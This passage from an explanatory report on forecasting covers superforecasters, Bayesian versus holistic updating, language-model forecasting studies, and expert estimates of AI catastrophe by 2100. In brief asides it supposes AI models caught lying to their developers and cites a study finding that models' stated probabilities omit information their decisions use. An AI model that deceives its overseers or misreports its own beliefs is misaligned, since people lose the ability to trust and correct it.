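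These gains are modest. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always gave the right answer a 54% chance would score about 0.42. Raising the 54% to 56% would improve that score almost as much as the first year's trained forecasters improved theirs. Working in a team helped more. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes an average advantage of 23% for teams over individuals.

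Chang and colleagues illustrate the use of base rates with the mistaken belief before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 4% of the world's countries had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them. Including chemical and biological weapons raises the figure to 13%, and counting only countries in the Middle East gives 3 out of 18, or 17%. An analyst who started from 3 out of 18 would have needed evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 45 to reach a probability of 90%. Analysts at the time may have thought they had such evidence, but Chang and colleagues found no record that they had considered the base rate.

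The course also covered the basic principles of updating, including that a revision should reflect the strength of the new evidence. But the experiments compared the whole course with no course, so they can't isolate the effect of teaching updating. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used in each explanation. Using a reference class went with better scores. Adjusting and updating, which forecasters ticked for 1,239 explanations, had no relationship with accuracy. Forecasters chose when to use each principle, so these results are only correlations.

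Averaging, another of the lessons, can give a very different answer from Bayes' theorem. Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, by the project researcher Pavel Atanasov, recommends averaging two conflicting election polls instead of picking one. This makes sense when both sources measure the same thing, because it avoids counting the same evidence twice. But suppose a forecaster starts at 10%, and each of two conditionally independent pieces of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. Either piece alone would justify 25% and both together 50%, but averaging the two 25% estimates gives only 25%, which ignores the added support from having a second independent piece. When the project combined many people's forecasts, its best formula gave a more extreme result than a plain average.

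Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy* summarizes a 2021 analysis by Tetlock, Mellers and two colleagues, which separated forecasters' errors into bias and random error. Training slightly reduced the random error. If it had the same effect on estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, it would make them less erratic without making them less biased.

### Superforecasters and Bayes' theorem

After each season, the project named the most accurate 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and grouped them into teams. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), which discusses *Superforecasting* by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, points out that every group has a top 2%, so the label does not show that they are a distinct type. Their skill seems real, though, since about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept the title in the second.

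Tetlock and Gardner write that many superforecasters know Bayes' theorem but "rarely crunch the numbers so explicitly". Tim Minto, the top superforecaster, made hundreds of updated forecasts without using the theorem once. He thought he had a better intuitive grasp of it than most people, but said he probably couldn't write it down from memory. According to Tetlock and Gardner, superforecasters care much more about the theorem's central idea of constantly updating in proportion to the weight of the evidence.

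People can therefore be very accurate on questions of this kind without stating likelihood ratios. We can't tell from Minto's record whether stating them would make people more accurate, because nobody had him forecast the same events both ways.

Superforecasters also combine explicit base rates with holistic judgment. The review gives the example of a forecaster estimating the chance of a war between North and South Korea in the next ten years. The forecaster might note that the two countries have not fought for about 50 years, which suggests at most 20% per decade, and then go down to 15% because the North has fewer allies than it used to. The 20% comes from an explicit base rate, and the reduction to 15% is a holistic judgment equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 0.7. The resulting estimates can be precise. Tetlock found that rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest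 5% or 10% made them noticeably less accurate.

Researchers also use Bayesian problems to look for good forecasters. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) includes an updating task from Edwards's research with Phillips in a larger set of tests. It reports that scores on the best selection of tests were closely related to forecasting accuracy. People who are good at such tasks may simply be good at reasoning in general, so this doesn't mean that calculating improves forecasts.

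### Small, frequent updates

*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a study of 743 of the project's forecasters, lists frequent updating among the predictors of accuracy. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) also measured the size of updates. On average, the 515 people in its sample, who worked alone on a total of 481 questions, gave two different answers per question and changed them by 20 percentage points at a time. Superforecasters working in teams gave about five answers and changed them by 11 points.

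The researchers randomly split each person's questions in half and used updating habits on one half to predict scores on the other. Forecasters who made small, frequent updates had an average Brier score of 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent ones. The first group was also better calibrated and better at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not.

Forecasters who updated often started out no more accurate than others, but they improved as a question went on, and they read more of the news the project supplied. Forecasters who made small updates were more accurate from the start. Their small updates may be a result of accuracy rather than a cause, because someone who begins at 15% on an event that never happens has less to correct than someone who begins at 60%.

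To test this, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with smaller or larger updates. For example, with updates 30% smaller, a forecaster who went from 25% to 45% and then to 9% would have gone from 25% to 39% and then to 14%. Shrinking the updates made the final forecasts up to 4% worse. Enlarging the updates by 20% to 30% made the forecasts 0.3% better, and 65% of the forecasters would have gained from larger updates. The researchers warn against concluding that telling people to make smaller updates would improve their forecasts.

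A second test seems to show the opposite. The researchers compared how much the forecasts moved with how much uncertainty they resolved, as Augenblick and his colleagues did for betting markets. On average, the forecasts moved too much, and only the small updaters moved by about the right amount. Both results could be correct if people overreact to minor news along the way but still finish too far from the truth. That would fit the results of the card experiments.

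The project assigned training at random, which provides some experimental evidence. Trained forecasters made updates that were 12% smaller on average, although the course did not explicitly teach this. A statistical analysis attributed 29% of the benefit of training to these smaller updates. But the researchers did not randomize the size of the updates. If the course improved people's first forecasts, that would have raised their scores and also reduced the size of the updates they needed later.

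The study measured updates in percentage points, which can be misleading for unlikely events. An 11-point update from 40% to 51% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, but one from 1% to 12% corresponds to a ratio of about 13.5. A forecaster who raises the probability of AI catastrophe from 1% to 2% has doubled the estimate, but the update is only one percentage point.

### Forecasters' written reasons

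Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, examined the reasons that the project's forecasters gave for 55,463 forecasts on yes-or-no questions. Each explanation was at least ten words long. The researchers predicted how 60 patterns of reasoning would relate to accuracy, then had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o score every explanation from 0 to 2 on each pattern.

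The researchers combined the patterns into a single score, which had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of an individual forecast and 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season, where luck matters less. The score was much better at identifying poor forecasts than at separating good ones from excellent ones. Extreme confidence, confirmation bias, oversimplification and reliance on gut feeling were associated with lower accuracy. Concrete facts and attention to timing were associated with higher accuracy, and none of the analytical patterns was associated with lower accuracy. These results are not necessarily evidence against holistic estimates, since a forecaster can study base rates and news carefully before making an overall judgment.

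Karvetski and colleagues had predicted that a pattern they called "Adjusting Up" would go with lower accuracy, but over a season it correlated with higher accuracy, at 0.15. The result for its counterpart, "Adjusting Down", did not contradict their expectations. The correlation for "Adjusting Up" accounts for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. The sample also included only the first explanation that each person wrote for each question, so the result is weak evidence about how to respond to later news and not a good reason to raise an estimate of AI risk.

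The researchers dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of explanations, including splitting a question into parts, as in a Fermi estimate. Slate Star Codex describes superforecasters as often splitting questions up. They may do so without writing it down, since half of all the explanations were 35 words or shorter, or the habit may be rare among ordinary forecasters. Either way, there are too few written examples to test whether splitting questions helps. The list of 60 patterns has no separate entry for stating likelihood ratios.

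In the same study, people who rated the quality of the explanations strongly favored longer ones, but length had almost no relationship with the accuracy of individual forecasts. A long table of likelihood ratios might also impress readers because of its length, even if the forecast is no more accurate.

### From months to decades

None of the project's training experiments randomly assigned some people to state likelihood ratios and others to judge the evidence as a whole. Edwards compared similar methods in the 1960s, but he used invented reports that had no right answers. Researchers could use a tournament to compare the methods on real events. In the project's third and fourth years, groups of roughly 100 people, each answering more than 30 questions, were large enough to detect gains of 6% or 7%. Such tests cost less to run on AI forecasters.

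Even a successful trial would be evidence about only some kinds of question. Tetlock explains in *A Short Course in Superforecasting* (2015) that tournaments need "well-defined outcomes in well-defined time frames", and "permanent loss of human control" is hard to define that precisely. The project's forecasters also had regular feedback, because they could see their scores throughout each season. Those in Atanasov and colleagues' sample answered 113 questions on average.

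Forecasts also become easier as the deadline approaches. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last, where lower is better. Untrained people working alone scored 0.46 and 0.26 in the same year. The superforecasters were well ahead from the beginning, but even they relied on later information for much of their accuracy. People forecasting events in 2100 won't have such information for decades.

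Some of this improvement comes from the passage of time. In September 2011, the project asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the share of past four-month periods with such a clash, and lowered their estimates as the weeks went by. If a clash is equally likely at any time, a 20% risk over four months falls to about 11% after two months without one. By contrast, a 5% risk of AI catastrophe spread evenly over 74 years would fall only to 4.9% after a year without one. There is also no reason to spread the risk evenly, because AI systems are becoming more capable.

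On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which decided one of the tournament questions. Trained teams had reasoned sensibly from the base rate, but they scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained individuals. Such bad luck averages out over many questions, but not over a single question such as AI catastrophe.

People have long disputed whether such a question can have a probability at all. Skeptics deny that probabilities apply to unique events, while others reply that every event is unique in some way, depending on how one defines the reference class (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). The tournaments support the second view for geopolitics, where forecasters gave useful probabilities for events that had never happened in exactly that form. But wars, elections and resignations have many close precedents, so the tournaments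 did not test people's ability to choose between reference classes as different as extinct species and past technologies.

Small probabilities are especially hard to check. Suppose that each of many unrelated disasters has a true risk of 1%, and that one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 3%. The first will have a better Brier score in the long run, but it would take about 400 such questions to show clearly that the lead wasn't luck. The project asked about 500 questions, and most were not about rare disasters. Superforecasters who estimate existential risks, as some did in the 2022 tournament, therefore earned their title on questions that could hardly test whether they can tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk.

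Atanasov and colleagues suggest that updating habits could help identify good forecasters when a question won't resolve for a long time. An organization could apply this to AI risk now by favoring people who revise their estimates often and by small amounts. But they caution that their findings may not hold where large, sudden shifts are common, as in clinical drug trials, where a few very informative results can decide the outcome. If AI develops through sudden breakthroughs, a forecaster who only makes small updates may underreact to the most important evidence.

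## Head-to-head tests on AI forecasters

Researchers can run the missing experiment on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A language model can start afresh each time, whereas a person who has already judged the evidence as a whole can't forget that answer before stating likelihood ratios. Researchers can therefore test both methods on the same evidence across hundreds of questions. They can also show the model one piece of evidence at a time and hide the running total, which Edwards suspected had influenced his students' ratios.

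To test an AI forecaster, researchers must keep the answers out of its training data and search results. They either ask about events that have not happened yet, or use past questions with a model whose training data ends before the outcomes and filter later pages out of its searches. Four studies have compared holistic and explicit forecasts in these ways, with conflicting results. All their questions had answers within months, so applying the findings to AI catastrophe requires extrapolation.

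### Asking a model to reason in Bayesian terms

The simplest way to get a model to update explicitly is to ask it to. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested each of 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 yes-or-no questions about elections, conflicts, the weather and other subjects. The control prompt was just a request for a probability. The Bayesian prompt was an instruction to start with a prior based on historical data or general knowledge, update it for each new piece of information, and finish with a posterior.

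The Bayesian prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.030 compared with the control. This is a large loss, because the models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In the main analysis, the only other prompt with a significant effect told the model to propose five answers and pick the best, and it also worsened the score.

The Bayesian prompt produced the most extreme forecasts, an average of 19.9 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the control. But more extreme forecasts were not always worse. Forecasts from the step-by-step reasoning prompt and the Fermi estimate prompt were both an average of 17.2 points from 50%. The step-by-step prompt scored 0.011 better than the control and the Fermi prompt 0.008 worse, and neither difference was statistically significant.

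Another prompt told the model to start from the historical frequency of similar events and then adjust for the particular case. It improved the score by 0.011 in the main analysis (not statistically significant) and by 0.016 in a simpler analysis (statistically significant). Because this prompt also starts with a prior, the prior is probably not why the Bayesian prompt worsened the score. The repeated updates are a more likely cause.

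The models could not search the web, so the "new" information came from their training. The prompt did not ask for likelihood ratios or warn against overlapping evidence, and the models did any arithmetic themselves. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect "superficial mimicry of Bayesian updating". Their result is a good reason not to rely on such a prompt, but weak evidence about a procedure in which a computer multiplies stated ratios.

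A second experiment added two models trained to reason at length before answering. One prompt, written by superforecasters, asked for the odds of the event, then the odds if each of two or three related statements were true, and then the overall odds. Forecasts made with this prompt scored 0.023 worse than the control. Wright and colleagues had found that most people were also less well calibrated when they gave odds, but this prompt also split up the question, so either change could explain the worse score.

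### Replaying the same searches

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, left the multiplication to a program. The study reports accuracy on the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √mean Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and someone who always says 50% scores 50. A mean Brier score of 0.09 gives an index of 70, and 0.16 gives 60.

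Murphy's main forecaster searches the web in up to ten steps. At each step, it rewrites a short summary containing a probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. Murphy calls it the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, but its forecasts are holistic because the model outputs each new probability without calculating it.

For the explicit version, Murphy reused the search results from 80 questions. A model rated, from 0 to 10, how typical each result would be if the event were going to happen and, in a separate call, if it were not. The program added 0.5 to each rating and divided the first by the second, so ratings of 8 and 5 gave a likelihood ratio of 8.5/5.5, or about 1.5. It then tempered the ratios and multiplied them.

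| Forecast | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic update | 70.4 | 0.088 |
| Best explicit update | 65.7 | 0.117 |
| Prior alone | 63.1 | 0.136 |

The same search results therefore improved on the prior's Brier score by 0.049 with holistic judgment and by 0.019 with explicit updating.

Murphy tested several versions of the explicit update, which differed in how much context the model saw with each result. The best tempering exponents ranged from 0 to 0.35, depending on the version. An exponent of 0 discards the evidence, and it worked best when the model saw the full text of all the earlier results without the forecaster's written summary of the evidence. An exponent of 0.05 shrinks a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1.1, and an exponent of 0.35 shrinks it to 2.2. The most accurate version replaced each search result, which averaged about 7,600 characters, with a summary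 of about 800. Explicit updating still scored worse, even though Murphy favored it by choosing the exponents on the same 80 questions used for scoring.

Such low exponents suggest that the untempered ratios greatly overstated the evidence. Double counting is one likely reason, since several searches on one question often turn up the same news. The prior may have contributed too, because for questions from prediction markets it was the market price, and traders had probably already read much of what the searches found.

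Shrinking every ratio also understates strong evidence. The rating scale can't produce a ratio above 21, and an exponent of 0.35 reduces that to 2.9. Even an official announcement that settled a question would have less than tripled the odds, while the holistic forecaster could treat it as decisive.

Murphy also asked the model directly for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which was always worse. The answers were inflated and often had the wrong sign, so the model counted evidence for an event as evidence against it, or the reverse. Edwards and his colleagues had found that people could judge ratios but not the separate probabilities, so advice on questioning people may not work for models.

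Explicit updating was also at a disadvantage on questions without a market price, because it started from 50%. Some such questions in Murphy's wider study asked whether a vaccine for a certain disease would exist within weeks or months, which had never happened in the past questions. Across 200 questions based on data, always forecasting the historical frequency scored 58.3 on the Brier Index, compared with 50 for always forecasting 50%. A holistic forecaster can use background knowledge about vaccines, while explicit updating has to move away from 50% using likelihood ratios. The ratings also came from Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model than the Gemini 3.1 Pro that Murphy used for most of the other experiments, so the choice of model may explain some of the gap.

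A method that rates each search result separately could miss connections between results, as one example from the wider study illustrates. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one of five runs, the holistic forecaster stayed at 65% through several inconclusive searches, then dropped to 28% in its final answer without finding anything new. It had combined two earlier observations, that the site used fixed map images and that the page looked old, and correctly concluded that nobody would update the map in time.

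The other four runs missed it too. The five forecasts averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so holistic judgment was also erratic.

Writing the evidence down helped some models even when they didn't multiply likelihood ratios. In a test on about 400 questions, adding a written summary of the evidence raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference for GPT-5.4. On market questions, it reduced the standard deviation of Gemini 3.1 Pro's repeated forecasts from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0.

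### Starting from a calculated baseline

Explicit updating won when it had a better prior. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure called AuditForecast, in which the model first looks for a quantitative way to estimate a baseline. To forecast whether a share price will be above a certain level next Friday, for example, the model can look up how much the price has been fluctuating and calculate the probability from a standard statistical distribution.

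The model then lists factors that might change the baseline, such as news of a ceasefire. It checks whether the baseline already reflects each factor (the scope check) and merges or removes factors that have the same underlying cause (the independence check). The model gives each remaining factor a number by which to multiply the odds, and the final forecast follows by arithmetic.

Cao and colleagues compared this with a narrative forecaster, which uses the same model to search the web, discuss the evidence in prose and then state a probability. Both methods forecast events that had not yet happened, so neither could find the answers online. The table gives Brier scores for GPT-5.4 on questions from two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi.

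| Questions | Narrative forecast | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, all | 0.1342 | 0.1225 | 0.1494 |
| Polymarket, stocks | 0.1063 | 0.0950 | 0.1265 |
| Polymarket, cryptocurrencies | 0.1599 | 0.1257 | 0.1582 |
| Polymarket, sports | 0.2538 | 0.2517 | 0.2540 |
| Kalshi, all | 0.1028 | 0.0870 | 0.1060 |
| Kalshi, finance | 0.0588 | 0.0524 | 0.0759 |
| Kalshi, entertainment | 0.1276 | 0.0943 | 0.1073 |
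| Kalshi, sports | 0.2258 | 0.2119 | 0.2263 |

AuditForecast also beat the narrative forecaster with two other models, but with those models it did not beat the market price on Kalshi. With GPT-5.4, neither method beat a constant forecast of 50% on Polymarket's sports questions, and the market price did not either.

Each method ran its own searches, so AuditForecast may have won partly by finding better evidence. A smaller test on 37 Polymarket questions is more informative about the individual steps.

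| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full AuditForecast | 0.0764 |
| Baseline alone | 0.0802 |
| Adding to or subtracting from the probability instead of multiplying the odds | 0.0807 |
| Holistic judgment of the factors | 0.0815 |
| No scope check | 0.0817 |
| No independence check | 0.0824 |

Only the full procedure improved on the baseline. Without either of the checks for overlap, the forecasts were worse than if the model had ignored the extra factors. But these differences are small and come from only 37 questions. Lowering a single forecast from 45% to 10% for an event that did not happen would improve the average score by 0.0052, which is about the difference between multiplying the odds and judging the factors holistically.

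Much of the accuracy probably came from the baseline. On 369 Polymarket questions about whether a value would pass some threshold, the baseline alone scored 0.0980, and adding the stated ratios improved the score only to 0.0938.

Because AuditForecast records its ratios, the researchers could examine them afterwards. For questions about stock prices, a language model reconstructed what had happened between the forecast and the outcome and compared it with the ratios. It judged that 73% of the ratios pointed in the right direction and 66% were about the right size. Ratios were overstated much more often than understated, which resembles people's tendency to exaggerate weak clues. The forecaster had included 74% of the important factors it could have known about. Only about half of the forecasts for April 22, 2026 included news about a ceasefire with Iran, a major cause of that period's rise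 in stock prices, even though the search summaries often mentioned it.

These percentages depend on hindsight. A model with data showing that a share price fell may mark a ratio as wrong even if it was reasonable at the time. A ratio of 2 in favor of an event could have been exactly right even if the event didn't happen. Scoring ratios properly would require many similar pieces of evidence with known outcomes.

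### Judging each piece of evidence alone

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) controlled the evidence more strictly, collecting one set for each question and using it for both methods. In the holistic method, a model read all the evidence at once and gave its forecast. In the paper's own method, the model received the question and a single piece of evidence in each call, and a program combined the answers with a prior.

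For most questions, the model described how strongly the evidence supported or opposed each possible answer, and a fixed table converted the description into numbers. For some questions, the table gave strongly supporting evidence an 85% chance of appearing if the answer was right and a 15% chance if it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 5.7. The prior came from past data where possible, and otherwise usually from a model that had not seen the evidence. When several items came from the same source, the program kept only one. It also repeated each rating and reduced the weight of items whose ratings varied.

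The researchers tested the parts of the method on 60 questions with GPT-5.4-mini. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence in its top answer and how often that answer was right. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate likelihoods, full method | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| Without repeated ratings | 0.222 | 0.122 |
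| Without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| Averaging instead of multiplying | 0.239 | 0.112 |
| One overall reading, given the same prior | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| One overall reading | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Separate likelihoods, no prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |

The prior was the most important part of the method. Without it, multiplying separate likelihoods was less accurate than judging all the evidence at once. Giving the holistic forecaster the same prior closed only 28% of the gap, so the prior does not explain the whole advantage. The extra computing does not explain it either, since averaging two holistic forecasts with the same prior used about as much text as the full method and scored 0.250.

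Grouping items by source improved the Brier score from 0.230 to 0.206, a large effect given that it only reduced the average number of items per question from 5.1 to 4.4. Keeping one item per website left 3.7 items and gave a worse score of 0.214, although calibration improved slightly. This stricter rule can discard independent reports published by the same website.

Tempering the likelihoods did not help here. Halving their strength (an exponent of 0.5) gave a score of 0.217, and doubling it gave 0.214. The method had already removed duplicates and reduced unreliable ratings, so there was less overstatement to correct.

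A data-based prior also helped the program catch mistakes. When forecasting the highest price of Apple shares on a particular day in January 2026, the model misread an analyst's long-term target of $190 as an estimate for that day. Recent highs averaged about $251, so the program rejected the item as implausible. It applied this rejection rule only when the prior came from real data.

These results should be discounted somewhat. On the full set of 347 questions, the method improved the Brier score for three of five models and left it about the same or slightly worse for the other two. GPT-5.4-mini, the model used in the detailed tests, was one of the two that gained most. More than half of the 347 questions were adapted from research puzzles with existing answers, such as identifying a cathedral from clues, although the method also did better on the actual forecasting questions in the smaller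 set. The researchers also averaged the Brier score over the possible answers, which lowers the scores. Giving each of four possible answers a 25% chance scores 0.1875, so a score of 0.206 can be worse than guessing uniformly.

### Why the results conflict

The studies compared explicit updating with holistic methods of differing strength. Murphy's holistic forecaster chose its own searches and revised its summary as it went, and it scored highest overall in a comparison with three other leading AI forecasters. The holistic reader in the 60-question test was a smaller model that read a fixed set of evidence once. Nobody has run Murphy's forecaster against AuditForecast or Chen and colleagues' method on the same questions. In all three studies, the researchers had designed the winning method and may have put more effort into it than into its rival.

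The choice of prior explains more of the conflict between these results. Chen and colleagues' method beat a holistic reading when it used its prior and lost when it did not. Murphy's explicit updates lost, but on many questions they started at 50%, which amounts to having no prior. AuditForecast started from a calculated prior and won.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Murphy's market questions had a good prior in the market price. There, the search results more likely repeated information already reflected in the price. AuditForecast's scope check addresses this overlap, and the 37-question test suggests that updating without the check makes forecasts worse. Murphy gave the model earlier evidence as context but didn't check separately for duplicates, relying on tempering instead. Chen and colleagues could leave the likelihoods at full strength because they had already removed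 duplicates.

How researchers ask for ratios also matters. The fixed table kept the model from giving an enormous ratio, and AuditForecast made it explain each factor's effect before choosing a number. Asking only for a logarithm has neither safeguard. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, raise a more general doubt about numbers from language models. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and separately asked what to do about it. The models' decisions reflected information about the patient's true condition that their stated probabilities left out, though the difference was small for the strongest models. This problem affects both methods, since holistic forecasts are also stated probabilities, but explicit updating depends on more stated numbers.

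Some questions suit calculation better than others. Many of AuditForecast's questions were about whether a price would reach a certain level or end in a certain range, which a statistical model can help to answer. Murphy's stock questions were about whether a price would be higher than on the day of the forecast, and every method did about as well as chance on them. Differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores across 12 versions of Murphy's forecasting system, while the choice of version accounted for 2.7%. A method's average lead can therefore depend heavily on which questions the researchers include.

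### From stock prices to catastrophe

Explicit updating did best when the prior came from data, and no such data exist for AI catastrophe. A forecaster could instead ask a language model for a prior without showing it any evidence, as Chen and colleagues did for some questions. But models learn from text that already includes many arguments and estimates about AI risk, so updating such a prior on the same arguments would count them twice.

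Removing duplicates would also be harder for AI risk. Chen and colleagues used at most six pieces of evidence per question, and many of the duplicates were easy to recognize because they came from the same report. Evidence about AI risk builds up over years, and two pieces can overlap without having the same source. If two laboratories each catch a model lying, and both models lie because they were trained in the same way, a program that groups evidence by source would count both discoveries in full. Tempering could compensate, but the exponents that worked best in these studies ranged from 0 to 1, too widely to suggest one for AI risk.

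The tests also provide little evidence about small probabilities. Murphy's system did not let the forecaster submit anything below 2%. This minimum hardly matters on ordinary questions, since a 2% forecast for something that doesn't happen adds only 0.0004 to the Brier score. For AI catastrophe, the same minimum would raise an estimate of 0.1% to twenty times its value.

Chen and colleagues found that their method's lead on the main accuracy measure grew with the time between forecast and outcome, from 6.8 points at 7 days to 11.9 at 60 days. They suggest that forecasters who judge the evidence as a whole stay confident as it becomes more indirect, while estimating likelihoods separately produces more cautious forecasts. If the same were true over decades, it would favor explicit updating for estimating the risk of AI catastrophe. But the trend comes from only 60 questions, and 60 days is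 a tiny fraction of the time until 2100.

People may not get the same benefit from judging evidence separately, because they can't forget one piece before looking at the next. An organization could give each piece to a different person, but anyone qualified to judge evidence about AI risk has probably heard about most of the other pieces.

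## Overall judgments of AI catastrophe by experts and forecasters

Most published estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe come from people who already know much of the evidence and report one overall probability. One of the most elaborate collections of such estimates came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects.

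### Four months of argument

Participants first made their forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. After that they joined mixed teams, and finally they read the arguments of other teams. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good written explanations. Because it could not reward accuracy about 2100, it used reciprocal scoring for years after 2030, in which participants also predict the answers of other experts and superforecasters and score better the closer they come.

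Participants did not have to base their answers on a calculation. One participant guessed that about an eighth of their group had copied the structure of Carlsmith's stage-by-stage estimate and put in their own numbers, so the results are mostly but not entirely holistic.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. These are the median estimates for 2100.

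| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | about four times as high |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Many participants thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe because it would be hard to kill everyone. Several teams pointed out that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down isolated tribes. The definitions of catastrophe and extinction count only deaths, so a permanent loss of human control that left most people alive would count as neither.

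Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence by Bayes' theorem, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially on questions where no outcome will soon prove them wrong. In support of this, they found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The same people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

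A less damning explanation is that both sides had already heard the main arguments, so hearing them again should not have changed anyone's estimate. The format may also have hindered discussion. Participants recall exchanging written comments with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates and sometimes waiting more than a week for a reply. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But even participants who heard no new arguments learned that a well-informed group disagreed with them by a factor of eight, which is a reason to reconsider. The institute later brought together a smaller group of skeptical and worried forecasters to find out why they disagreed.

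People who were good at predicting other participants' answers, as measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of every risk. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure had a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI. This would support low estimates if people who predict opinions well also predict events decades away well, but nobody has shown that they do. The superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring also came from predicting one another. They belong to a small community and often discuss forecasts, so they may have already known what their colleagues thought.

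### The first resolved questions

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this is because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

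Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the results that occurred on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
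| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios would probably overstate the evidence that the experts understood AI better, because all four outcomes reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models. The product is about 65, which would be strong evidence, but the correct figure is probably much closer to the ratio for a single outcome.

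Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, but the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The superforecasters also expected less change in AI than the experts did, which made their forecasts less accurate in that field.

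Underestimating how soon AI becomes powerful is different from underestimating how much harm powerful AI would do, so the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction may not be too low by a similar proportion. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labor or transform the world to a similar degree, arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

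These answers suggest that if both groups became certain that such AI was coming, the superforecasters would multiply their estimate by about four and the experts theirs by three. The experts' estimate would still be six times as high as the superforecasters'. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what powerful AI would do, which none of the resolved questions tested. The calculation is rough because it uses medians, only about 20 AI experts answered, and the two surveys defined extinction slightly differently. Someone surprised by AI's abilities might also decide that they had been wrong about its dangers.

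The institute also divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and found no significant relationship between accuracy and estimates of any long-run risk. Part of the reason may be that the participants most and least worried about AI had agreed closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. When two people predict the same events, the outcomes can't show which of them is right about 2100. A question on which the groups disagreed may be more informative. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, the outcome will favor the experts by a likelihood ratio of nine on the arrival of such systems, but it won't be a test of their estimates of whether those systems will kill people.

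### Forecasts of AI progress since the tournament

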